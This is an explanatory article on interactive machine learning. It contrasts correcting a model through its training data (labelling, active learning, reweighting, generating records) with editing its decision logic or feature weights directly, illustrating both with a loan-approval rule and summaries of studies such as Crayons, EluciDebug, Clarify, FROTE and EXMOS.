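# Data-level and model-level feedback in interactive machine learning: labelling, feature editing and editing the model's logic

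## What can a person change when a machine-learning model gets something wrong?

In interactive machine learning, a person builds a model in repeated short rounds of inspecting its output, giving feedback and seeing the updated model. People have used this method to pick out hands in camera images, sort email and steer film recommendations. The person may correct the examples the model learns from, or she may directly rewrite the rule it uses to make decisions. Either approach can repair a mistake, but they differ in what else they change and in how much of the model she has to understand first.

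### A loan rule and how to judge it

Suppose a bank keeps records of past loan applicants, and a loan officer has marked each record with the decision the bank should have taken. A learning algorithm searches the records for a pattern and produces this rule:

*Approve the applicant if income is at least 50,000 and the applicant does not live in district P. Otherwise refuse.*

The rule is a classifier, a model that sorts cases into classes (here "approve" and "refuse"). Each applicant is an instance. Income and district are features, the properties of an instance that the model uses. The officer's mark is the label, the answer the model should give for that instance.

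Training is the search that produces a model from a set of labelled instances, called the training set. A model overfits when it fits its training set so closely that it picks up accidents of those particular records and does worse on new applicants. Developers therefore hold back some labelled instances as a development set, which they use to check the model while they are still changing it, and others as a test set, which they use once, at the end. Keeping these two sets separate is more important when people edit the model by hand, because a person who keeps adjusting a rule until the development score goes up is fitting the rule to the development set, much as an algorithm would.

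Two scores describe the errors. Of all the applicants whom the model approves, precision is the share who deserved approval. Of all the applicants who deserved approval, recall is the share whom the model approves. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is lower than the ordinary average of precision and recall when the two differ. A model with precision 0.9 and recall 0.5 has an F1 of about 0.64, while the ordinary average is 0.70.

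### Places to step in

Now the officer looks at a refused applicant who earns 64,000 and lives in district P. She thinks the refusal is wrong. Perhaps a factory closed there one year and many borrowers fell behind on their payments, which the records still show. The link between the district and missed payments would then be a spurious correlation, a pattern that holds in the training data but should not guide decisions.

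A person can relabel the case the model got wrong, for example by changing "refuse" to "approve" on that record, and the algorithm then trains again. Because thousands of other records are unchanged, the new rule may well be identical to the old one.

She can also change which cases the dataset holds, by adding creditworthy applicants from district P or removing the records from the year of the closure. Or she can drop the district feature, so that the algorithm has to find a rule without it. The rest of the rule may then change too. The algorithm might use an income threshold of 55,000, or another column that tracks the district, such as the branch where people applied.

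Or she can delete the district clause herself, which leaves the rule "approve if income is at least 50,000". No training takes place, and the threshold stays the same. Every applicant from district P who earns enough now gets a loan. The change is quick, but nothing in this step checks the shortened rule against the records. If the bank trains a new model on the same records next year, the clause may come back.

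Data-level feedback changes the labels, features or make-up of the dataset the model learns from. Model-level feedback directly changes the model's decision logic, such as a rule, a threshold or a curve. Deleting the clause is model-level feedback. The officer's other options are data-level, although this is debatable for dropping the feature.

The mathematics of training shows where these changes land. Chen, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates*, start from the standard formula for supervised learning, which is learning from labelled instances:

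θ̂ = arg min over θ in Θ of the sum, over all (x, y) in D, of L(x, y; θ)

Here D is the dataset, and each instance in it has features x and a label y. θ is one setting of the model; for the loan rule, that is an income threshold and a list of excluded districts. Θ is the set of all permitted settings. L is the loss, a penalty for wrong answers. Training finds θ̂, the setting in Θ with the smallest total loss. A practitioner who wants a different result can change D, L or Θ. Relabelling changes D. Deleting the clause by hand is an extreme change to Θ, because it leaves only one permitted setting, the one the officer wrote.

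A person can also change the loss, which the division into data and logic leaves out. The officer might decide that refusing a good applicant is five times as bad as approving a poor one. In ManiMatrix, a tool that Kapoor and colleagues built in 2010, a person clicked arrows on a table of the classifier's errors to ask for fewer of one kind, and the software recomputed the decision boundaries to match. Whether to call this data-level feedback is partly a matter of taste, because multiplying the penalty on one instance by five gives the same total loss as including that instance in the dataset five times.

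A practitioner can implement the same request in any of three ways. Chen and colleagues give the example of a public official who wants a project's chance of funding to rise with the population it serves. The practitioner can add or remove data points until the model behaves that way, add a penalty to the loss for every violation, or restrict the search to models that have the property built in. The wording of feedback therefore does not determine what kind of feedback it is. An expert may state a general rule, for instance that everyone under 18 gets a negative label, and the practitioner may use it only to label unlabelled records, without building the rule itself into the model.

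### The interactive loop

None of these changes has to be interactive. *Power to the People*, a 2014 review by Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, describes how specialists in applied machine learning usually collected the data, chose the features, picked and tuned an algorithm and assessed the result. The people who would use the model, or who knew its subject, supplied data and answered questions. In one project, specialists grouped protein structures by computer and then met with biochemists, who objected that two proteins did not belong together or that a group was too small. The specialists then adjusted the settings and brought new groups to the next meeting. Such a cycle changes several things about a model at once, so it is hard to tell which comment had which effect.

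Amershi and colleagues distinguish interactive machine learning by its updates, which are rapid (the model changes immediately after the input), focused (only one aspect changes) and incremental (no single update changes the model drastically). A person can therefore see what each action did and steer the model by trial and error, even without knowing anything about learning algorithms. The review covers only people who are deliberately trying to improve the model, which excludes cases such as a website that adapts to somebody's clicks without their knowledge.

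The term "interactive machine learning" entered research on human-computer interaction with a 2003 paper of that title by Jerry Fails and Dan Olsen of Brigham Young University, and with their tool Crayons. Crayons was meant for designers with no background in image processing who wanted to build camera-based interfaces, such as a hand tracker. A companion paper by Fails and Olsen, *A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction*, explains how it worked. The designer loads some photographs and creates a "crayon" for each class, such as skin and background. She paints a few strokes of each on an image. The software trains a classifier on the painted pixels, classifies every pixel in the image and shows the result as a half-transparent colour overlay. She looks for errors, paints corrections over them and has the software train a new classifier.

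Fails and Olsen wanted each round of training to take one to three seconds, and this requirement determined most of their design. Each pixel had about 175 features, and a designer could easily produce 100,000 training examples in a few minutes of painting. They chose decision trees, which are branching series of yes-or-no questions, because building a tree discards irrelevant features quickly. In 2003 they ruled out neural networks as far too slow to train, but CoExplain, a system from 2026, puts a small neural network behind a decision tree that people can edit.

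Their worked example took three rounds. After the first strokes, the classifier labelled too much of the picture as background. The designer painted more skin on the hand, and the next classifier got most of the hand right but mislabelled parts of the background as skin. Another round of painting fixed that. In the second round she had painted only the hand, but she noticed the new errors elsewhere because she could see the whole image. An officer who relabels one loan application has no comparable view of how the change affects all the other applicants.

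Crayons was purely data-level. The designer added labelled pixels but never saw or edited the decision tree. Fails and Olsen said the classifier was meant to reflect the examples she had given it, rather than to predict what she would want in new situations. If it failed on a new image, she could paint on that one too. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) points out that a person working this way can only guess at the model's logic from changes in its behaviour, so it is hard for her to anticipate which correction would help.

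A person can also build the classifier directly. *Interactive machine learning* (Ware, Frank and colleagues, 2000) used the term in its title before Fails and Olsen did, for a tool that let people do this. In the software, described on Ware's page *userClassifier*, the person sees a scatter plot of any two features she picks, with a decision tree beside it. She draws a polygon around a cluster of points, and the polygon becomes a split in the tree. If she gets stuck, she can hand a branch over to a learning algorithm. The journal version (2001) reported that people often built good classifiers without help from an algorithm, even when they were not experts in the subject. They did well when a few features were enough for good predictions, but standard algorithms had the advantage when many features interacted. The loan rule has only two features, so it is close to an ideal case for this method.

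### One claim, two distinctions

A quarter of a century after Crayons, Chen, Bai and colleagues at the National University of Singapore (2026) write in *Editable XAI*, the paper that introduces CoExplain, that most earlier interactive systems rely, as Crayons did, on data-level feedback: labelling instances, modifying features or curating datasets. (The paper shares no author with the 2022 paper by a different Chen.) They call corrections to instances "local". A person who has to look at examples one at a time can easily miss a global misalignment, a disagreement between the model's general decision logic and what she knows or intends. They write that model-level interaction "remain[s] underexplored".

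The claim comes from the related-work review of a paper that proposes a model-level system, and it rests on selected citations rather than a count. The survey by Teso and colleagues allows a rough check, though it covers only methods in which the person and the model exchange explanations, and it is not meant to be complete. Its overview table has 22 entries. Six of them turn the person's feedback into changes to the data, and ten add a term to the loss. Only one, an email classifier called EluciDebug, has the person adjust the model's parameters directly, and three apply the feedback after the model has produced its output. In this sample, direct editing of the logic is indeed rare, but data-level methods are not the majority. The largest group, which changes the loss, does not fit the division into data and logic.

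There is a more basic difficulty. The claim joins two distinctions that can come apart. One concerns where the feedback enters, through the data or through the logic. The other concerns how far it reaches, to one case or to many. The loan model has examples of every combination:

| | Reaches few applicants | Reaches many applicants |
|---|---|---|
| **Enters through the data** | Relabel one refused applicant | Double the weight of every record from district P |
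| **Enters through the logic** | Move one threshold deep in a large decision tree | Delete the district clause |

Reweighting a group's records can change the model's decisions about everyone in that group without any editing of rules. In an example from the 2022 taxonomy by Chen and colleagues, a lawyer objects that a dataset for predicting reoffending holds too few people from a minority group. Collecting more records may cost too much, so the practitioner gives the group's existing records more weight. The lawyer's feedback is about the dataset as a whole rather than individual examples, and the correction likewise applies to the whole group.

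Model-level feedback, however, can be very narrow. Suppose the bank replaces its two-part rule with a tree of several dozen branches, one of which handles self-employed applicants over sixty who already have a mortgage. The officer lowers the income threshold on that branch from 70,000 to 65,000. She has edited the model's logic, but the edit affects only applicants who reach that branch with an income between the two figures. If she did it to rescue one applicant, without checking who else it affects, it is also a local correction, which is a change made in response to one instance or one step without considering its effect on the rest. The 2026 paper by Chen and colleagues contains a similar case. Alongside data-level systems, it discusses a method that corrects specific mistakes using gradients, which are also used to train neural networks. They describe the method as local, but it changes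 the network's weights rather than the dataset.

A readable model still has the advantage of showing how widely a rule applies. A person reading the rule can see that it covers everyone in district P, which they couldn't see from a single application. This advantage depends on the rule being short enough to take in, and a good summary of the data could offer something similar.

Researchers classify feature editing as a change to either the data or the model's logic. The 2026 paper counts modifying features as data-level feedback. The 2022 taxonomy classifies adding and removing features as changes to the parameter space Θ, because a model with three features has a different form from a model with two. Both classifications are defensible for the loan rule, because when the officer drops the district, she both deletes a column from the records and rules out every model that uses that column.

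Papers also disagree about how to classify changing a feature's weight. EluciDebug, which Kulesza and colleagues presented in 2015, lets a person raise or lower the importance of a word in sorting her email. Teso and colleagues class this as adjusting the model's parameters. The 2026 paper by Chen and colleagues cites the same work among rule and decision-tree interfaces that are typically "post-hoc aids rather than manipulable model components". That description fits EluciDebug badly if the person is setting the weights the classifier uses. How rare model-level feedback appears depends a good deal on whether feature editing is counted as model-level.

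## What does labelling examples or changing the dataset do to a model?

Correcting a label changes one entry in the dataset. The learning algorithm then refits the model to the whole dataset, so the effect of the correction depends on the rest of the data and on the algorithm.

### One label among thousands

Minimising the total loss is the same as minimising the average loss per instance, which is the form *Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024) uses. In a dataset of 10,000 bank loan records, each record has a weight of one ten-thousandth in that average.

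Suppose 200 of those records belong to applicants who live in district P and earn at least 50,000, with 180 labelled "refuse" and 20 labelled "approve". The algorithm has to choose between the old rule, which excludes district P, and a shorter rule that uses only income. The rules give different decisions only for these 200 people. The old rule gets 20 of them wrong and the shorter one gets 180 wrong. If the loan officer relabels one refused applicant as "approve", the errors become 21 and 179, so the algorithm still returns the old rule. She would have to relabel 81 applicants before the shorter rule made fewer errors, 99 against 101. Her first 80 corrections therefore don't change the model's decisions, while the 81st changes the decision for everyone in the district who earns at least 50,000.

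Other algorithms would respond differently. A nearest-neighbour model gives each new applicant the label of the most similar record on file, so relabelling one record changes the outcome only for applicants whose closest match is that record. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight and turns the total into a probability. Relabelling one record can shift all the weights slightly, which may change the outcome for a few borderline applicants in other districts.

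### Choosing which cases to label

Because a single label changes a model so little, it helps to choose carefully which instances to label. In active learning, the algorithm selects the instances that a person labels. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) describes the usual cycle. The algorithm trains on a small labelled set, picks one or more instances from a large unlabelled pool for a person to label, adds the newly labelled instances to the training set, and trains again.

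A common way to pick is uncertainty sampling, which selects the instance whose label the model is least sure of. The University of Maryland's *Active Learning* (2014), a set of lecture slides, gives this formula for the "least confident" version:

x* = arg max over x of [1 − P(ŷ | x)]

Here ŷ is the label that the current model considers most probable for the instance x. Take three unlabelled applicants:

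| Applicant | Model's answer ŷ | Probability of that answer | Uncertainty score | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Approve | 0.55 | 0.45 | Approve |
| B | Refuse | 0.80 | 0.20 | Refuse |
| C, from district P, earns 64,000 | Refuse | 0.96 | 0.04 | Approve |

The algorithm asks the officer about A.

Labelling the examples a model is least certain about, known as uncertainty sampling, often saves work. In one of Settles's examples, a logistic regression learned to separate newsgroup posts about baseball from posts about hockey. After 30 labels, its accuracy, averaged over ten splits of the data, was 0.810 with uncertainty sampling and 0.730 with random selection. Settles also gives a toy example with two clusters of points, where accuracy was 0.9 with 30 chosen labels and 0.7 with 30 random ones. This comparison is less convincing because the random draw was probably unlucky, given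 that the clusters are so far apart that the best straight line would classify about 98% of the points correctly.

In the table, however, the model is wrong only about applicant C, who is last in the queue, so the officer can answer every question correctly without ever seeing C. Settles notes that uncertainty sampling concentrates on instances near the model's decision boundary, on the assumption that the model already handles the rest adequately.

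*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) studies errors in which a model assigns a wrong label with high confidence. These typically happen when the training data differ from the data the model is used on. The model's own probabilities don't reveal these errors, so a person has to find them. The paper's method groups instances with similar features and confidence scores, then spreads the person's checks across the groups, favouring those where errors have already turned up.

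More labels will not fix every confident error. *Exploratory Machine Learning with Unknown Unknowns* (2020) deals with errors that arise because the dataset lacks a feature. If the bank's records don't show whether an applicant has since repaid an old debt, people who have repaid look the same in the data as people who haven't. The bank then needs to add a column for repayment, because more labels from the officer won't separate the two groups.

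Examples labelled through active learning also make a poor test set. They are a biased sample of the data, according to lecture slides from UT Dallas. If the officer measured accuracy on the borderline applicants she had labelled, the result would probably understate the model's overall accuracy, and it would still not reveal the problem with applicants like C.

Uncertainty sampling may also select redundant instances, neglect parts of the dataset and overreact to outliers (Holm, 2025). *VILOD*, Holm's master's thesis, presents a labelling tool for object detection, the task of finding and naming the objects in an image. The tool shows the images on a map that places similar ones close together, along with heatmaps of the model's uncertainty, and the person decides what to label next. Holm compared three strategies for using the tool against automatic uncertainty sampling. All three were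 competitive with it, and the strategy that drew on every cue on the screen produced the best final model. Holm tested each strategy in only one use case of five rounds, so the ranking could easily be due to chance.

### When the labeller tires or changes her mind

Labelling is slow, dull work, though researchers on active learning often call the person doing it an "oracle", as if her labels were always right. Settles calls labelling thousands of documents tedious and often redundant, and cites an estimate that marking the individual sounds in one minute of speech can take nearly seven hours. Some algorithms make the work harder by generating artificial examples for people to label. When Baum and Lang tried this with handwritten characters in 1992, many of the generated images contained no recognisable symbol.

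People also revise their idea of what a label means while labelling. Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014) call this concept evolution in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*. The loan officer might begin by refusing seasonal workers and decide, 300 records later, that seasonal pay is steady enough. Her dataset then contains both policies. An algorithm that minimises the number of errors will tend to follow whichever label is more common among seasonal workers, so if she changed her mind late, the model may still refuse them.

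Kulesza and colleagues built a labelling tool in which people sort items into groups as they label them. The groups keep earlier decisions in view and make them easier to revise. In experiments, including a controlled laboratory study, people labelled more consistently with the tool than with ordinary labelling. Consistent labels ought to help training, but they don't guarantee a more accurate model.

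Labellers can disagree with each other even if none of them changes their mind. Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017) point out in *Revolt* that incomplete or ambiguous guidelines lead people to interpret a concept differently. Screening out careless workers doesn't solve this, because careful workers may disagree too.

Software can catch some inconsistent labels. CINCER, one of the systems that Teso and colleagues survey, asks a person to double-check a new example when its label looks suspicious. Older labelling mistakes may have caused the suspicion, so CINCER also shows the training examples that most support it to the person, who can relabel the new example, the older ones or both.

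### Add, delete, relabel, reweight

A person can also change many records at once. Any of four operations would eventually get rid of the clause about district P, if the algorithm simply chooses whichever of the two rules makes fewer errors:

| Operation | Change needed before the shorter rule wins | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Relabel | Change 81 records from "refuse" to "approve" | Overwrites earlier judgements |
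| Add | Find 161 more applicants who deserve approval | Slow and expensive |
| Delete | Remove 161 records labelled "refuse" | Leaves 39 of the 200 records |
| Reweight | Count each "approve" record slightly more than nine times | Makes 20 people decide for the whole district |

Relabelling needs about half as many changes as adding or deleting records, because each relabelled record gives the old rule one more error and the new rule one fewer. Reweighting needs no new data, but if one of the 20 "approve" labels is a mistake, that mistake also counts nine times.

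In practice the algorithm has more than two rules to choose from, so each operation may have side effects. For example, the 161 deleted records also held information about income, and without them the algorithm may learn a different threshold for the entire bank.

### Health workers and a flawed dataset

In *EXMOS*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) gave health workers this kind of control over a dataset and varied the explanations that guided them. The participants were nurses, paramedics, healthcare assistants and trainees who had experience with diabetes patients. They worked on a model that was trained on the records of 768 women and predicted diabetes from eight measurements. The researchers chose this dataset for its faults, including outliers and a suspicious number of zeros.

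Participants could drop a measurement, or limit its range, for example to exclude patients over 80. They could also pick from a list of data problems and have the software correct them. After each change, the software retrained the model and updated a dashboard. The dashboard came in three versions:

- The data version showed the distribution of each measurement, notable patterns and an overall score for data quality.
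- The model version showed the most important risk factors and the top decision rules. The rules came from a surrogate explanation, a simple readable model trained to imitate the complex one.
- The hybrid version showed everything.

All of these were global explanations, which describe the whole model or dataset rather than a single prediction.

In the larger of two studies, 70 people had 15 minutes to raise the model's accuracy as much as they could. The hybrid group's final scores were significantly higher than those of either other group, and 88.8% of its 18 members improved on the starting accuracy. Its members also reported a heavier workload. The dashboards made no significant difference to trust or understanding.

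For the other two groups, the paper reports that 59.25% of people improved the model with the data version and 40% with the model version. The difference between their final scores was not statistically significant (p = 0.102). The percentages don't match the reported group sizes. They fit 16 people out of 27 and 10 out of 25, but the paper lists 25 people in the data group and 27 in the model group, so either the sizes or the percentages may be swapped. The error is more likely in the sizes, because a separate count of attempts also favours the data version, with 64% of manual changes raising the accuracy, against 46% with the model version.

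Interviews with 30 other health workers in the second study help to explain the pattern. Sixteen of them agreed that global explanations of the model were not enough on their own and gave them nothing to act on. They relied on their own knowledge to judge which measurements mattered. One participant saw the accuracy go up and the explanations change, but couldn't tell why the accuracy had improved. Another noticed the zeros in the data version and suspected a fault in the system rather than in the patients. A person can fix this kind of error for many records at once.

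Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude that global explanations of a model are a poor guide for people changing its data. That conclusion is plausible, but the participants could not edit the rules they were shown. A nurse who disagreed with a rule had to guess which patients or measurements to remove so that retraining would produce a better one. The same explanations might work better for someone who can edit the rules directly.

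The accuracy gains are also less reliable than they look. The dashboard showed the model's accuracy on the test set, and the researchers told participants to keep whichever settings gave the highest accuracy. The test set was therefore used as a development set, and some of the improvement may not carry over to new patients. The study had no group without explanations, and 63 of the 70 participants were under 30.

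### A phrase that reweights the training set

Clarify, a system that Lee and colleagues built for image classifiers, lets a person describe a model's mistake in a few words, then finds the training images that the description covers. To measure how well the description matches each image, it uses CLIP, a neural network that turns images and text into lists of numbers that software can compare.

Clarify shows the user labelled images of one class, with those the model classified correctly on one side and those it misclassified on the other. In Lee and colleagues' example, all the images show squares, but the correctly classified ones are blue and the misclassified ones are red, so the user types "red". Clarify sorts the images by how well they match that phrase and gives a score from 0 to 1 for how well the phrase separates errors from correct answers. If the score is low, the user tries another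 phrase. Because the images already have labels, the display includes errors the model made with high confidence, which uncertainty sampling tends to miss.

Clarify then uses the phrase to divide the training images of that class into a matching set, D>, and a non-matching set, D≤. It retrains the last layer of the network to minimise the larger of two average losses:

max( L(D>), L(D≤) )

A made-up example shows how this differs from ordinary training. Suppose 950 photographs of waterbirds have water in the background and 50 have forest. The model's average loss is 0.1 on the first set and 2.0 on the second, or 0.195 over all 1,000. Suppose a change to the model would make these losses 0.3 and 0.5. Ordinary training would not make this change, because the overall average would rise to 0.31. Clarify would make it, because the larger loss would fall from 2.0 to 0.5. The 50 forest photographs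 count as much as the other 950 under Clarify, without anyone adding or relabelling images.

Lee and colleagues tested Clarify with 26 non-experts on two image datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA. In Waterbirds, the model can mistake a land background for a sign of a land bird. In CelebA, the model has to recognise blond hair but partly relies on gender. The main measure was worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup the model classifies least accurately, such as waterbirds on land. The table compares Clarify with ordinary training and with Group DRO, a method that needs a label for the misleading attribute on every training image.

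| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary training | Clarify, average participant | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 63.4 | 69.8 | 81.3 |
| Waterbirds, all images | 96.0 | 84.1 | 88.1 |
| CelebA, worst group | 31.1 | 83.7 | 89.2 |
| CelebA, all images | 95.4 | 93.2 | 91.8 |

The result on CelebA is impressive for an average of 2.7 minutes' work per dataset, although balancing the two classes, with no human feedback, already raised worst-group accuracy to 65.8%. The trade-off on Waterbirds looks poor, because worst-group accuracy rose by about 6 points while overall accuracy fell by about 12. The Clarify figures also use each participant's best phrase, which the researchers identified afterwards by its worst-group accuracy. A real user would have to choose a phrase without knowing that figure. Participants typed some helpful phrases, such as "forest", but also "eyes" and "wings".

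The researchers then used Clarify themselves on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found 31 misleading patterns. For instance, the model recognised sliding doors in buildings but missed them on cars. Retraining with all 31 descriptions raised average accuracy on the neglected images from 21.1% to 28.7% and lowered overall accuracy by 0.2 points. Lee and colleagues found the patterns and measured the improvement on the same validation images, so the gain on new images could be smaller. The 31 short descriptions changed the weight of training images across 31 classes, which nobody could do by correcting images one at a time.

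### A rule that becomes training records

*FROTE* (Alkan, Wei and colleagues, 2022) starts from a rule and generates artificial records that follow it. For example, a lender may have just lowered the age at which it approves loans. Its old records reflect the old policy, and enough new ones may take a long time to accumulate.

Say the rule is "approve if age is under 30 and income is at least 40,000". If the lender permits it, FROTE first relabels or drops the old records that contradict the rule. Then it takes a real applicant who fits the rule, finds a similar applicant who also fits it, and creates a new record somewhere between the two:

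new value = first value + ω × (second value − first value), with ω a random number between 0 and 1

If the first applicant is 22 and earns 44,000, the second is 28 and earns 56,000, and ω is 0.5, the new applicant is 25 and earns 50,000. The label comes from the rule, so it is "approve" even if the bank refused both real applicants. When too few real applicants fit the rule, FROTE looks for applicants who meet only some of the rule's conditions, but every new record must meet all of them.

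FROTE adds these records in batches and retrains the model after each batch. For a single rule, it judges the result by a score that it tries to make as small as possible:

J = P(covered) × (disagreement with the rule, among the people it covers) + P(not covered) × (loss on the original labels, among everyone else)

It keeps a batch only if J falls. The second term protects applicants the rule doesn't cover, so each batch is checked for wider effects, unlike when somebody simply relabels a few records.

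Alkan and colleagues ran FROTE on eight public datasets with three learning algorithms. The extra records improved the results beyond what relabelling alone achieved. The advantage was largest when the training set contained no records covered by the new rule, so there was nothing to relabel. It was also larger for logistic regression than for the tree-based algorithms, perhaps because a linear model needs more data before its boundary moves. Many of the gains were small. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average improvement was 0.003 for a random forest on the Adult dataset and 0.056 for logistic regression on wine ratings, and the results varied widely from run to run. Past a certain point, adding more records lowered overall performance.

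Overlay, an earlier system, leaves the trained model unchanged and applies the person's rules as patches on top. In a comparison on a breast cancer dataset, FROTE improved the combined score by 0.030 to 0.041, depending on the algorithm. The gentler version of Overlay hardly changed the score, and the stricter version lowered it by more than 0.2.

In these experiments, the researchers simulated human feedback by extracting rules from a trained model and altering them at random. The results therefore show how well FROTE carries out a rule, but not whether people would write good rules.

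Clarify and FROTE both work only through the training data, but a single phrase in Clarify can change decisions about a whole class of images, and a single rule in FROTE can change decisions about a whole age group. An officer who used FROTE to drop the exclusion of district P would leave her correction in the dataset, so next year's model would learn from it too. If she instead deleted the clause from the model by hand, it could return when the model was retrained. However, FROTE doesn't guarantee that the retrained model will follow her rule in every case, because the model also learns from all the other records.

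## What happens when a person tells a model which features matter?

A corrected label gives a learning algorithm the right answer for one instance but not the reason for it. Suppose an email program files a message about a hockey final under "baseball". If the user moves the message, the correction doesn't show whether the topic, the sender or some incidental word should have determined the label. With feature-level feedback, the user supplies the reason, usually by pointing to a word.

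### Four things to say about a word

The program's classifier uses a list of words as its features. Adding "goalie" to the list lets the classifier count a word it had not used before, though the training messages still determine which sport the word indicates. Removing "thanks" stops the classifier from using that word. Reweighting changes how much a listed word counts, for instance by making "goalie" stronger evidence of hockey.

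A person labels a feature by naming the class it indicates, as in "this word indicates spam". The person doesn't say how strongly the feature indicates that class, so the algorithm's designer has to decide how much weight to give the label relative to the training data.

### One word in a naive Bayes classifier

Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, show how EluciDebug turns a person's opinion of a word into a number. EluciDebug is a prototype email program that lets people add, remove and reweight words. Its classifier, multinomial naive Bayes, gives each class c a score and picks the class with the highest:

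score(c) = Pr(c) × product over all listed words n of Pr(wₙ | c)^fₙ

Pr(c) is the share of training messages that belong to the class, and fₙ is the number of times word n occurs in the new message. The classifier is "naive" because it treats every word as a separate piece of evidence. It estimates the probability of a word in a class like this:

Pr(wₙ | c) = (pₙc + Fₙc) / (Σ pₓc + Σ Fₓc)

Fₙc is the number of times the word occurs in the training messages of class c, and the sums run over all the listed words. The prior count pₙc adds imaginary occurrences to the real ones. It is usually 1, so that a word that has never occurred in a class doesn't reduce the whole score to zero. In EluciDebug, each word has a coloured bar for each class, and dragging a bar upwards raises pₙc.

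Take a made-up case with ten listed words and equally full folders. The ten words occur 40 times in the hockey messages and 40 times in the baseball messages, and "goalie" occurs once in each. Its probability in either class is (1 + 1) / (10 + 40) = 0.04, so it is no help in telling them apart. The owner knows better and drags the hockey bar until the prior count reaches 11:

Pr(goalie | hockey) = (11 + 1) / (20 + 40) = 0.20

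"Goalie" is now five times as likely in a hockey message as in a baseball message. The next table uses the example of a new message that contains "goalie" and "game" once each. "Game" occurs 4 times in the hockey folder and 9 times in the baseball folder.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "Goalie" in hockey | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| "Game" in hockey | 0.10 | 0.083 |
| "Goalie" in baseball | 0.04 | 0.04 |
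| "Game" in baseball | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Probability that the message is about hockey | 33% | 68% |

The message moves to the right folder, but "game" also becomes weaker evidence of hockey, although the owner didn't edit it. The extra imaginary occurrences enlarge the denominator for every hockey word. For a message with "game" and no "goalie", the probability of hockey drops from 33% to 29%.

A fixed prior count would have less effect as labelled messages accumulate. With ten times as many real occurrences of every word, the probability of "goalie" in hockey would fall to (11 + 10) / (20 + 400) = 0.05. EluciDebug prevents this by scaling the prior counts in proportion to the real ones. They become 110 and 200, so the probability stays at 0.20.

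This mechanism also shows why researchers disagree about whether reweighting is data-level or model-level feedback. The owner sets a parameter of the classifier directly, yet the result is the same as if "goalie" had appeared ten more times in her hockey messages. DUALIST, the tool that Settles (2011) presents in *Closing the Loop*, also raises the prior count, but the person only labels the word. Every labelled word gets the same increase, which the developer tunes.

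### Suggestions on paper

EluciDebug's few controls let people give only some of the feedback they want to give. In *Toward Harnessing User Feedback For Machine Learning* (2007), Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues let 13 students with no background in computer science correct an email classifier in any way they liked. The students worked with printouts and pens, because people criticise a rough prototype more freely than something that looks finished. The emails came from an employee of the energy company Enron, who had sorted them into four folders, and each printout explained why the classifier had chosen its folder.

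The students made 331 criticisms and suggestions:

| What the student wanted | Share |
|---|---|
| Use different words | 53% |
| Change how much a word counts | 12% |
| Read the text differently, for instance by treating forms of a word as one | 10% |
| Combine words, such as a first and last name | 5% |
| Use relations between messages or people | 4% |
| Other, mostly changes to the algorithm itself | 16% |

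Adding, removing and reweighting words would cover about two-thirds of these. The rest need more than a word list. For example, one student wanted a message filed under company news because the chairman had sent it, but a classifier that uses only a message's contents has no feature for the sender's rank.

Stumpf and colleagues estimated that the algorithms of the time could incorporate 27% of the suggestions without significant changes. Another 24% were of the same simple kinds but relied on common sense, such as knowing that "qualifications" is related to job applications. In 2007 a system would have needed a separate source for that knowledge, but a large language model now already has much of it.

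The explanations also influenced what people suggested. Of the requests to change a word's importance, 69% came from students who were looking at lists of keywords rather than rules or similar emails. Some complaints were about the explanation rather than the classifier. One student objected that "points" was the only keyword, but the classifier had used every word in the message and the printout showed only a few, so changing the classifier in response would have been a mistake.

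### Keywords in a live classifier

In *Integrating Rich User Feedback into Intelligent User Interfaces* (2008), Stumpf, Sullivan and colleagues connected people's keywords to a working classifier. The group had already tried turning feedback into constraints that a naive Bayes classifier had to satisfy during training, but accuracy fell or barely improved. Some constraints were already satisfied, so they changed nothing, and others restricted the classifier so much that it learned poor parameter values.

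The new method, user co-training, gave the keywords more influence. For each unlabelled email, the software added up the weights of the person's keywords for each folder. It then took the ten emails with the widest gap between the two highest totals and added them to the training set, each labelled with its highest-scoring folder. A few keywords could therefore produce new training labels that nobody had checked.

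The study used logs from 30 people, who had 40 minutes to work on 50 emails. The classifier started with another 50 emails that were already labelled. For 60% of the participants, adding keyword feedback produced a more accurate classifier than their folder corrections alone. The effect ranged from a gain of 45% to a loss of 47%. People who took longer between filing emails tended to do better, which suggests that careful choices helped.

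Other factors besides the keywords also caused trouble. The participants were sorting a stranger's mail, and their choice of folder matched the original owner's only 64.2% of the time. The classifier was also unstable even without keywords. For one participant, its accuracy rose and fell until it had about 70 training emails, and adding the 51st email alone made it misfile almost everything in one folder. Every participant's classifier showed the same instability.

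Twelve of the 43 people who answered the questionnaire complained about sudden mass changes, which the program marked in red. A person would adjust one keyword while reading one email, and most of the inbox would move to a different folder. A word's weight applies to every message that contains it, so this kind of feedback can easily affect more messages than the person intended.

In further experiments the group published in 2009, the features people chose tended to repeat what the classifier already had or to over-constrain it, according to *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning* (Wu, Weld and Heer, 2019). Wu, Weld and Heer's own study of adding and removing features in sentiment analysis found no improvement on average.

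### When only a few documents have labels

Earlier work was more encouraging. Raghavan, Madani and Jones (2006), in *Active Learning with Feedback on Both Features and Instances*, asked whether people can recognise useful words before the algorithm has enough data to find them. They used every label in the dataset to rank words by information gain, which measures how much a word's presence reveals about the class. Then they mixed the top 20 with much less useful words and showed them one at a time to eight people, mostly graduate students in computer science. Each person marked each word as relevant or not, but did not have to say which class it indicated.

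On average, people found 65% of the top 20 words, and 58% of the words they marked were in the top 20. For an algorithm trained on 50 labelled documents, the figures were 38% and 35%. People took 2.8 seconds to judge a word and 14.3 seconds to judge a document. One participant often confused reports of company earnings with reports of acquisitions, but she still missed only six of the 20 useful words for earnings.

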